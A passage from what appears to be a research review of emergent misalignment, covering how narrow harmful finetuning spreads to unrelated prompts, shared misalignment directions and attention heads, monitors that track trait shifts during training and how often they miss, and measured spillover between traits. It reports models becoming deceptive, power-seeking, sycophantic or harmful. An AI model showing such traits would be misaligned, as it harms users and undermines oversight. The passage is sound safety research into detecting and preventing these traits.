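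| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
| Half removed by a language-model judge | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

The geometric filter reduced the number of misaligned answers by 34.5%, from 87 to 57. In Gemma-2 9B, the number fell from 62 to 27, compared with 53 after random removal. The filter beat the judge by only two answers in the smaller model, which could easily be noise.

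The reduction looks better compared with the 56 misaligned answers that the smaller model gave after training on secure code alone. Even a filter that removed every insecure example might not do much better than 57. This also limits what the experiment can show, because the filter may only have distinguished insecure code from secure code, which would be less useful than identifying the most damaging insecure examples. The perplexity is slight evidence that some insecure examples remained, because the model still predicted insecure code as well as it did after random removal. Counting how many examples of each kind the filter removed would help settle this.

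### Distance from the training prompts

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict which prompts would draw harmful answers from a finetuned model. For each test prompt x, they computed

distance(x) = 1 − cos(**h**(x), **μ**),

where **h**(x) is the residual-stream activation at the prompt's last token and **μ** is the mean of the same activation over the training prompts. Both came from a middle layer of the model before finetuning.

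This distance doesn't use the training answers. Datasets of good and bad medical advice would have the same **μ** if they contained the same questions. The distance can therefore help predict where misalignment will appear, but not whether it will.

The test prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Li and colleagues sampled 2,000 and kept the 822 on which a small model, instructed to be evil, gave a clearly harmful answer. They fully finetuned six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, in 12 combinations. GPT-5.4 scored each finetuned model's answers for evil from 0 to 100.

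They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20, and compared each group's distance with its mean score. Across the 12 combinations, the average rank correlation was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers. The average correlation for the same models without the finetuning was −0.07, so the closer prompts were not simply ones that already drew more harmful answers.

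#### What the grouping hides

A correlation across group averages can be much stronger than the correlation across individual prompts. If the scores scatter independently around a straight line, averaging 20 of them divides the variance of the scatter by 20. The groups' average Pearson correlation of −0.72 could then arise from a correlation of only about −0.22 across individual prompts, in which case distance would explain about 5% of the variation in individual scores.

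Some of this scatter is measurement error, because the judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human scores and each prompt got a single answer. Averaging removes this error, but the result still supports forecasts about groups of similar prompts much better than forecasts about any one prompt.

#### The choice of layer

For each finetuned model, Li and colleagues reported the layer with the strongest correlation. With about 42 groups, chance correlations have a standard deviation of roughly 0.16, so choosing the best of several dozen layers could not produce −0.73 by chance alone. The correlation also appeared at many layers. But selecting the best layer probably makes the average correlation look somewhat too strong, and Li and colleagues did not do the same for the models without finetuning. Anyone forecasting a new run would have to pick the layer before seeing the results.

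The choice of distance measure also matters. In Gemma-3-27B finetuned on insecure code, straight-line distance gave a correlation of the opposite sign: more distant prompts got more harmful answers. The activations at that layer all pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.99, but varied widely in length. Straight-line distance therefore mostly measured length, and prompts with longer activations got more harmful answers. The cosine ignores length, but its values here spanned only 0.04, which left little range for ranking the prompts.

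#### Open-ended prompts

A request for advice gives a model more room to be harmful than a request to translate a sentence, so if open-ended prompts also lie closer to the training data, distance could seem to predict misalignment when openness is the real cause. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score how open-ended each prompt was. They found that more open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the medical, financial and sports data, which account for eight of the 12 combinations, but found no strong relation for insecure code.

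The open-endedness of the prompts therefore can't easily explain the results for insecure code, which were just as strong. The four models trained on insecure code had an average correlation of −0.75 on the full set of 2,000 prompts. For the other datasets, open-endedness, distance or both could explain the results. Comparing equally open-ended prompts at different distances would separate the two explanations.

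Some prompts may also tend to get harmful answers from any badly behaved model. Li and colleagues checked this by making the original models misbehave without finetuning, either by instructing them to be evil or by showing them eight evil answers. The table gives the correlation between distance from the insecure code and harm.

| Model | Finetuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil | Shown evil answers |
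|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |

In three of the models, only finetuning produced a strong negative correlation. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment spreads outwards from its training data and is not a general switch to an evil persona. In Olmo, however, instructing the model to be evil produced as strong a correlation as finetuning did. This weakens the argument, because Olmo's result may reflect the prompts more than the training.

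#### Changing the format and wording

Changing the training data gives more direct evidence than these correlations. Li and colleagues wrote the same content as either a request for advice or a coding task. The code versions were further from the test prompts in activation space, and changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. This fits the distance account, although rewriting advice as code changes more than that distance. They also found that misalignment directions extracted from finetuned models do not always transfer between datasets.

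Distance failed to predict changes in the harmfulness of answers when a prompt's wording changed but its meaning did not. Appending random tokens to Betley and colleagues' eight questions produced an average spread in harmfulness of 52 to 74 points between versions of the same question, depending on the model. Distance had correlations of only −0.06 to −0.12 with these differences, and of −0.23 to +0.07 with differences between paraphrases.

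A direction fitted to the data did better. Li and colleagues used regression to find the direction in the original model's activations that best predicted the finetuned model's scores on the 822 prompts. Projections onto this direction correlated with the scores at 0.53 to 0.75 for appended tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. Because fitting the direction requires scores from the finetuned model, the method could extend a finished set of tests to new prompts but cannot replace the training run.

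### Learning which prompts are vulnerable

The same limit applies to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied jigsaw puzzles. They took the activation **a**ᵢ for each test question i at the final layer of a 32-billion-parameter model, layer 64, before finetuning. They used either the last prompt token or the mean over the prompt, and computed

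zᵢⱼ = (**a**ᵢ·**d**ⱼ)²

for 150 random directions **d**ⱼ. They then fitted a Lasso regression, a linear model that sets many of its coefficients to zero, to predict how harmless the finetuned model's answers would be on a scale from 0 to 100. Each score was an average over at least 50 answers.

The table shows the share of variance explained on questions left out of the fit.

| Model and finetuning data | Test questions | Last prompt token | Mean over prompt |
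|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, risky financial advice | 1,414 general | 39% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, risky financial advice | 320 about harm | 49% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, insecure code | 320 about harm | 38% | 22% |

Zhang and colleagues' regression explained 22% to 52% of the variance in scores. This is a fairly strong result because it is for individual questions, whereas the correlations are for groups of prompts. The regression's typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 points from always guessing the average. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the regression explained almost no variance in any of 200 runs with shuffled scores.

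However, the regression has to learn from questions that the finetuned model has already answered, and it doesn't use the finetuning data, so it learns which kinds of question are vulnerable in that one model. Activations from the pretrained model, before it had learned to follow instructions, worked about as well, explaining 27% to 48%. This suggests that the regression relies on fairly basic properties of the questions, such as their topic. It could also be using the activations' length, since the sum of many squared random projections is roughly proportional to the squared length.

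In another measurement, which did use the training data, Zhang and colleagues found the 128 main directions in which the training prompts' activations varied before finetuning. They calculated what fraction of each test prompt's activation lay in the space spanned by those directions. They then compared this fraction with how well the test prompt's activation shift from finetuning could be reconstructed from the main directions of the training prompts' shifts.

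Test prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts before finetuning later moved in more similar directions. At layer 32, using the last prompt token, a curve fitted to the overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity on average, compared with 3% for random directions. At layer 64, it explained only 26%. The relationship between overlap and later movement is good evidence for the **k**·**q** part of the formula. But the experiment measured changes in activations, and two prompts can shift in the same direction without producing equally harmful answers.

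### Why prompts and traits need to be considered together

A distance measured from the training prompts would be the same for two datasets that answer the same medical questions, one with unsafe advice and the other with flattery. But the two traits may not spread equally far. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to be sycophantic on medical or legal questions, sycophancy on other topics generally rose to about the same rate as on the trained topic. Unsafe advice spread less evenly. The depth of the trained layers affected how far unsafe advice spread, but hardly mattered for sycophancy. The researchers suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily.

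A projection difference gives one number per trait for the whole dataset, so it can predict a rise in "evil" but not whether the rise will affect all conversations or only those close to the training data. Predicting which traits will change and predicting which prompts will be affected also require different tests. Hunter and colleagues average each trait over all its test questions, which suits the first kind of prediction but hides differences between prompts. A developer worried about a particular use, such as medical questions, would need to predict both the trait and the prompts on which it appears.

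## Activation and weight directions measured during or after finetuning

Once finetuning has begun, researchers can compare the changed model with the original. They may do this to catch unwanted changes without running a full set of behavioural tests. They also want to know whether different datasets change a model in the same way. If so, a direction found in one finetuned model could help predict the spillover from the next dataset.

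### The convergence claim

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that finetuning on different harmful datasets produces nearly the same direction for misalignment. The researchers studied versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct finetuned with LoRA on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each finetuned model, they built a trait direction for misalignment at each layer from its mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Unlike a persona vector, this direction comes from a model that is already misaligned.

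Nadaf (2026) reviews this work in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* and reports that the directions from different datasets had cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. Soligo and colleagues also ablated the direction to test whether it matters. If **v** is the direction scaled to length 1, ablation replaces each activation **h** with **h** − (**h**·**v**)**v**, which has no component along **v**. Ablating the layer-24 direction at every layer cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and ablating it at layer 24 alone cut them to 4%. Ablating the same direction removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two models trained on other data.

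The successful transfer is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the cosine similarities. Any model that distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones will have some direction that separates them, and all these models started from the same checkpoint, so their directions might agree even if finetuning had barely changed how they represent harm.

Nadaf avoided this problem by comparing the finetuning shifts of models trained on the same three datasets. An index of how closely the shifts agreed averaged 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. The effects on behaviour were asymmetric, which a single cosine could not have predicted. Training on financial advice raised the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones by 51 on medical questions, while training on medical advice raised it by only 11 on financial questions.

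### A nearly perpendicular vector with a similar effect

Soligo and colleagues also induced emergent misalignment with a rank-one LoRA, which adds (**a**·**x**)**b** to a layer's output, where **x** is the layer's input and **a** and **b** are trained vectors. The text changes only how much of **b** is added, so **b** acts much like a steering vector. Yet **b** had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Nadaf points out that this is 2.9 standard deviations above zero for random vectors in 5,120 dimensions, but the two vectors are still almost perpendicular.

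One explanation is that **b** contains a small component that causes misalignment and a lot that is irrelevant to it. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's output reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 13%. **b** has a cosine of only 0.04 with that direction, so the component along it accounts for 0.16% of **b**'s squared length. It seems to matter far more than its size suggests, though most of the misalignment remained after its removal.

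The other explanation is that later layers turn both vectors into similar changes. By layer 40, the changes caused by the two vectors had a cosine of 0.42. For example, a layer that maps (1, 0) to (2, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 2) turns perpendicular inputs into outputs with a cosine of 0.8. A low cosine at one layer is therefore weak evidence that two changes will affect behaviour differently.

### Shared weights and attention heads

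*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025) found convergence in the weights too, with updates from different harmful datasets having high cosine similarities and lying largely in shared low-dimensional subspaces. Models made by interpolating between two finetuned models also remained harmful. If the two datasets had taught unrelated ways of being harmful, the interpolated models might well have lost the behaviour.

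These results may not apply to large models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the study covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they found no consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code in models of that size.

Interventions give more direct evidence that different datasets rely on the same parts of a model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified a sparse set of weights linked to misalignment in one domain and pruned them. Finetuning the pruned model on a different harmful domain produced less emergent misalignment than usual.

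Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct finetuned on the same three kinds of advice. They copied the output of one head at a time from a finetuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations towards the misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads were among the top five for all three datasets. They then replaced the outputs of each finetuned model's top five heads with the original model's outputs.

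| Finetuning data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the selected heads reduced misalignment more than replacing any of ten random sets of heads from the same layers, though the test used only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir built all three misalignment directions from the same answers, written by the medical model, which makes the overlap between the top heads less surprising.

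### Directions from code-format data

The convergence results above come mostly from advice datasets, which share a format as well as harmful intent. Li and colleagues, whose distance experiment predicted which prompts would draw harmful answers, also extracted misalignment directions from models trained on other kinds of data. This data included unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and code versions of the medical and aesthetic datasets.

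| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
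| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

Format seems to affect the similarity between directions more than content does. The directions for medical advice and aesthetic preferences had a cosine of 0.80, though the subjects have little in common, while those for the same medical content in two formats had a cosine of only 0.46. In behavioural tests, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly found that misalignment carried over well to new subjects when the task, such as tutoring, stayed the same, but fell sharply when the task changed.

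Li and colleagues then took the direction from the insecure-code model and ablated it in the version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced them to 1.30%.

Ablating the insecure-code direction **v** had a large effect even though **v** is almost perpendicular to the medical direction. One possible reason is that ablation removes each activation's whole component along **v**, not only the part that differs between misaligned and aligned answers. If activations normally have a component of 10 along **v**, ablation moves each one by 10, whatever the cosine between **v** and the medical direction. This could disrupt something that normally restrains harmful answers. Ablating random directions along which activations have equally large components would help show whether the effect is specific to **v**.

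The two sets of results are compatible. Soligo and colleagues found convergence among LoRA models trained on advice. Li and colleagues, who mainly used full finetuning, also found high cosines among advice datasets, so the training method is unlikely to explain the low cosines between advice and code datasets. A developer could reasonably use a direction from bad medical advice to check a model trained on bad financial advice, but not to check one trained on insecure code.

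### Monitoring seven traits during training

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses several trait directions at once to detect misalignment as it develops. It covers four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, and seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence.

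1. Before finetuning, they built a direction for each trait from contrasting instructions, much as for persona vectors.
2. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations at the last prompt token.
3. They projected this average onto the seven directions and subtracted the original model's values. The result describes the finetuning shift with seven numbers.
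4. For each model, they fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these numbers.

They fitted the random forests on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture containing some compliance with harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics problems. One axis explained 78.6% of the variation in the final shifts, and movement along it mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. However, the seven directions overlap, so even random shifts of the same size would give a main axis that explained up to about 55%.

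The test used three new datasets, with 468 saved versions of the models (checkpoints) from 36 training runs. Nghiem and colleagues called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, which was true of 217. They compared the seven traits with simpler measurements:

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
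| Position along the main axis | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Length of the whole activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Shift along one "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The share of dangerous checkpoints the monitor missed depended on the choice of directions. It missed 43.9% with seven random directions and 36.9% with directions for seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality.

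The monitor rarely gave advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm four times before the misalignment rate crossed 6%, 16 times at the same checkpoint, and four times afterwards. Before using it, a developer also needs finetuned models with known misalignment rates, so it saves testing only if the developer plans many similar runs.

Performance fell when the training setup changed. A monitor fitted to LoRA runs still ranked checkpoints from fully finetuned models well (AUC 0.92 to 0.93), but it missed about 22% of the dangerous ones. Under full finetuning, the shift reached its final size within ten steps instead of growing over about 60, so its size no longer had the same relationship to misalignment. The random forests that Nghiem and colleagues fitted to the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied to Qwen 14B. Refitting them on Qwen 14B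 runs reduced the misses to 16.4%.

### How much of the shift comes from narrow finetuning itself

A finetuning shift can be large with little or no misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. The dangerous answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, compared with at most 0.46% for the harmless ones. Yet in Llama and Qwen, the harmless data produced shifts 72% and 65% as large as the dangerous data did.

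The direction of the shift also sometimes failed to distinguish harmless from harmful training data. In Llama and Gemma, the shifts from training on mathematics problems and on bad medical advice both had cosines of about 0.98 with the main axis, and only their lengths clearly differed. Much of this movement is drift, the part of a change that occurs regardless of what the model learns.

Another part of the shift identifies the topic of the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly finetuned models with their originals on random web text. They averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens and translated the averages into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks" and "investments", even though the web text was unrelated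 to finance. Adding the differences to the activations also made the models write text resembling their training data.

Another language model, given information from the activation differences and allowed to ask the models five questions, identified at least the broad purpose of the finetuning in 91% of cases. Without that information, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces came from overfitting. If every training example is about finance, a model can lower its loss by favouring finance in every context. They tested this in three models trained on false facts by restoring the original activations along the direction of the trace. The loss on the training data rose in all three models, while the loss on ordinary text fell in two. Mixing in unrelated text also weakened the traces, even with only one unrelated document for every ten training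 documents, but some models then learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no trace.

The shifts from medical and financial advice may agree partly because the datasets share a format, or because of drift, rather than because of misalignment, which complicates the evidence for convergence. Nadaf's comparison with random adapters cannot rule this out, because random adapters were not trained on any narrow dataset. Finetuning on good medical and financial advice would be a better control.

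### Detecting misalignment and predicting which trait changes

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor detects misalignment very well, but it doesn't predict which behaviours will change. Suppose one finetuned model deceives users in 20% of the deception tests and never seeks power, while another seeks power in 20% of the power-seeking tests and never deceives. If there are as many tests of one behaviour as of the other, both models have an overall misalignment rate of 10%. A monitor that predicts 10% for both is exactly right about the overall rate, but a developer can't use it to work out which problem to fix. Predicting a row of the spillover matrix requires a separate forecast for each behaviour.

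The seven coordinates can't simply fill this gap. Nghiem and colleagues caution against reading them as separate measures of the seven behaviours. The traits that helped detection most also differed between models. The median rank correlation between two models' trait rankings was only 0.04, and no trait appeared in the most useful set of three for all four models. A large shift along the honesty direction may therefore help detect misalignment in one model without showing that the model has become less honest.

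*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open-weight models, using 13 finetuning datasets. Models with similar overall misalignment rates could have very different behavioural profiles.

### Raw activations and sparse features

How much finetuning appears to change a model also depends on how researchers represent the activations. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fully finetuned the small model Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving mathematics problems, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Chopra compared activations on the same texts before and after training, directly and after a sparse autoencoder converted them into features. The table gives the cosines at layer 22, the deepest of the three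 layers tested.

| Finetuning task | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence follows | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Finetuning appears to have changed little by the raw cosines but a lot by the sparse ones. This is partly because raw activations often share a large component that hardly varies. Suppose finetuning changes an activation from (100, 10, 0) to (100, 0, 10). The cosine is 0.99, although the third feature has replaced the second. A sparse autoencoder subtracts a fixed vector before computing features. If that vector is (100, 0, 0), what remains is (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), which have a cosine of zero.

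Even a raw cosine of 0.96 isn't negligible, because for two vectors of equal length it corresponds to a change 28% as long as the original vector. Sparse features, however, can exaggerate small changes. The autoencoders Chopra used set any feature below a threshold to zero, so if the threshold is 5, a drop from 5.1 to 4.9 removes the feature.

Chopra did not compare either cosine with tests of spillover, so neither shows how far behaviour changed. They also measure something different from the cosines between misalignment directions. A model's activations can have a cosine of 0.96 with their original values after each of two finetuning runs, even if the two runs shifted them in completely different directions.

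### When misalignment appears during training

To test when misalignment appears, Schreiber and Goldstein finetuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and on secure code. They saved checkpoints regularly and looked for the last one at which the insecure-code model was not significantly more misaligned than the secure-code model. Only two of the 12 became misaligned with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

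In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task by the last safe checkpoint. That checkpoint can still come early in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1's was at step 8 of 40, when it had already learned at least 93% of the task. A checkpoint counted as safe if the test found no significant difference, so smaller changes may have begun earlier.

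By contrast, all 12 models trained on bad medical advice became misaligned, on average after only 38.6% of the training progress. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that reckless medical advice is closer to the behaviours their test measured, which included disregard for human safety. Learning the target was therefore hard to separate from becoming misaligned.

They also cite earlier evidence from 7-billion-parameter models that the cosine similarity between a weight update and a misalignment direction can detect misalignment during training. When finetuning on insecure code, a developer would need to keep checking this similarity after the model seems to have learned the task.

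### Whether the first step already points towards misalignment

Misalignment appears late in finetuning, so the starting gradient may not predict it well. Nadaf tested such a prediction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using the margin between misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf calculated the cosine between the first Adam step on each dataset and the direction that raises this margin fastest. Giordani's study of insecure-code gradients did not make this comparison.

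| First step on | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Ordinary harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code with the link between request and answer destroyed | 0.0316 |
| No data (a random direction) | 0.000003 |

All the real datasets had cosines far above chance, but harmless chat scored higher than insecure code, so the cosine could not identify the dangerous dataset.

The forecast did better when the code stayed the same and only the request changed. A first training step on insecure code raised the margin more than a step on the educational version in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two steps shared, and it did not appear in the models' own answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version, which is the opposite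 of the gradient-based forecast.

The first step helped predict which prompts would be affected. Its estimated effect on each group of prompts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change in the margin, even after 375 training steps. Most of this correlation came from prompts whose margins moved easily under either dataset, so the first step largely predicted drift.

Nadaf also compared the finished weight updates of the three advice models with the gradient of the margin. These models were broadly misaligned, but their updates pointed towards misalignment a fifth to a seventh as strongly as the first step on insecure code did. An update that makes a model broadly misaligned can therefore score low against the gradient at the starting point, probably because the update is far too large for the first-order approximation.

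## Direct measurement of spillover between finetuned traits

Researchers need a full spillover matrix to check forecasts for separate behaviours. Hunter and colleagues built such matrices and compared many forecasts with them. They did not test gradient cosine, but their results show how well a geometric forecast would have to do to be worth using.

### The design of the experiment

The 24 traits include undesirable ones, such as power-seeking, narcissism and spitefulness, and welcome ones, such as cooperation and caring about the user. Others are harder to classify, such as utilitarian ethics and claiming to be sentient. The three models were the chat model Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained version Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers raised each trait in four ways:

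| Method | Procedure | Models | Runs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instruct the model to show the trait | Qwen chat, Nemotron | 2 of 48 |
| Examples in the prompt | Show eight questions with answers that display the trait | Both Qwen models | 8 of 48 |
| Supervised finetuning | Train a rank-32 LoRA on 50 answers that display the trait | All three | 10 of 72 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Sample eight answers per prompt and reward those that display the trait more | All three | 4 of 72 |

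Below, S(A → B) is one cell of a spillover matrix, the change in trait B's score after one of these methods has raised trait A. Scores are on a standardised log-odds scale, which Hunter and colleagues call logit-z. On this scale, a rise from 90 to 95 out of 100 is a larger change than a rise from 50 to 55.

GPT-5.6-luna judged every answer in two stages. It first rated how much evidence the answer gave about the trait, and the researchers discarded answers rated below 50 out of 100. The model then scored the remaining answers for the trait. Without the first stage, an answer about cooking might get an arbitrary score for power-seeking.

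Each trait had 50 training questions and a separate set of test questions. Each question had two reference answers, one high and one low on the trait, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of these answers. To keep other traits out of the data, the researchers scored every reference answer on all the other traits. If a question's two answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait, they removed the question, had a model rewrite it, and kept the version with the least spillover. They then generated new questions to replace any still missing.

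Nine of the ten discarded finetuning runs targeted agreeableness, neuroticism, caring about animals or caring about the user, and barely moved the target trait. Finetuning for the two caring traits failed in both chat models but not in the pretrained model, perhaps because the chat models already scored high on them. Finetuning for neuroticism failed in all three models, so the finetuning results have no row for it.

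The finetuning was very short. One pass over 50 answers, or about seven steps in batches of eight, was enough for the Qwen models, while Nemotron needed three passes. In most of Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's models, the main gradient directions had rotated by step 16, so a gradient measured before training might have stayed valid for a larger part of these runs than it would in ordinary finetuning.

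Finally, the researchers finetuned three copies of each model on neutral datasets, which had the same form as the others but targeted no trait. Any change in these models comes from the finetuning itself or from incidental features of the data.

### What predicted the spillover

The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured spillover from supervised finetuning.

| Forecast | Rank correlation | What it requires |
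|---|---|---|
| Spillover in other models finetuned on the same data | 0.71 | Other models trained on the trait and tested |
| Spillover from a system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 | Tests of the prompted model, no training |
| Drift | 0.58 | The same model trained on other traits and tested |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 | Descriptions of the tests |
| Change after finetuning on neutral data | 0.34 | A few neutral training runs |
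| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 | Psychological research |
| The model's forecast of its own spillover | 0.24 | Questions to the model |
| Mirrored effect, from B to A | 0.18 | The same model trained on B and tested on A |

The best forecast, which scored 0.71, came from assuming that a model would respond like other models trained on the same answers. The same approach scored 0.83 for system prompts, 0.63 for reinforcement learning and 0.54 for examples in the prompt. But the models shared the training answers, the test questions and the judge as well as the target trait. If the cooperation answers happened to be curt, all three models could learn to be curt, and this would raise the forecast's score. The 0.71 therefore doesn't show that another dataset for the same trait would have the same side effects.

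System prompting is probably the most useful way for a developer to forecast spillover, because it needs no training. The developer instructs the model to show the trait and runs the tests, and the resulting forecast is as good as one from drift. Any geometric measure taken before training should at least beat this 0.58, since otherwise its only advantage would be saving the time it takes to run the tests.

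#### The forecast from representation geometry

Claude Opus 5.5 read the test questions, system prompts and scoring instructions before making its forecasts, but saw no results. In most conditions, Hunter and colleagues told it to assume a theory of spillover. One was that traits are roughly linear directions in activation space and that spillover is proportional to how closely those directions align.

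Forecasts with an assigned theory scored between about 0.21 and 0.35, including the one based on geometry. This is weak evidence about geometry, because Claude had no access to the models' activations and couldn't run code, so it had to guess from the descriptions which trait directions would align. These guesses scored poorly, but measured directions might do better or worse.

Claude received no theory in one of the two best conditions. In the other, it was told to assume subliminal transmission, in which training data carries hidden signals from the model that wrote it and causes broad, nonspecific spillover. That assumption may have helped because much of the measured spillover was nonspecific.

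The forecast from human psychology also predicted spillover from the cosine between two traits, here using their loadings on six factors, such as empathy and self-enhancement. Claude assigned the loadings based on research about people, and the cosine was reduced for traits with no good human counterpart. The forecast correlated at 0.49 to 0.71 with measured spillover onto narcissism, power-seeking, claims of superintelligence and compliance with harmful requests, but at −0.14 with spillover onto self-preservation. Where the predicted effect was sizeable, the measured effect was typically about 0.63 times as large.

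Outside forecasters did no better. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026), written by a member of the team, reports on a public challenge to predict spillover from finetuning that raised or lowered a trait. The 16 forecasts, including some from the original study, scored between 0.19 and 0.30, against a best possible score of 0.85. An outside entry called Quine scored 0.36 when its 672 blank cells were ignored and 0.28 when they were counted as forecasts of no spillover.

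### Drift

The drift forecast ignores the trait being trained. To predict the effect of training on A on trait B, Hunter and colleagues averaged the effects on B of training on every other trait:

forecast for A → B = mean of S(A′ → B) over all A′ other than A and B.

If training on three other traits raised sycophancy by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the forecast is that training on a fourth will raise it by 0.6. This simple rule's rank correlation of 0.58 means that the choice of measured trait accounts for about a third of the variance in the ranks, regardless of what the training was meant to do.

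Neutral data moved Qwen3.5-9B in the same directions, but less far:

| Trait measured in Qwen3.5-9B | Drift | Neutral data |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Across all traits and models, drift and the effects of neutral data correlated at only 0.46, so the two are distinct. Drift is an average over datasets that each have a target. Many of these targets are undesirable, so drift could include effects that several of them share.

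Hunter and colleagues suggest that finetuning partly undoes a model's chat training. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift on the 24 traits correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the pretrained model and the chat model. Some of this correlation could arise because traits with extreme scores have more room to move back towards the middle of the scale. Controlling for the starting score lowered the correlation to 0.72, which still supports their explanation for this model.

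A geometric measure that detects drift towards the pretrained model could predict much of the spillover without identifying anything specific to the finetuning data. To show that a measure predicts more than drift alone does, researchers would need to compare it with drift or test it on the spillover that remains after subtracting drift.

### Why spillover is asymmetric

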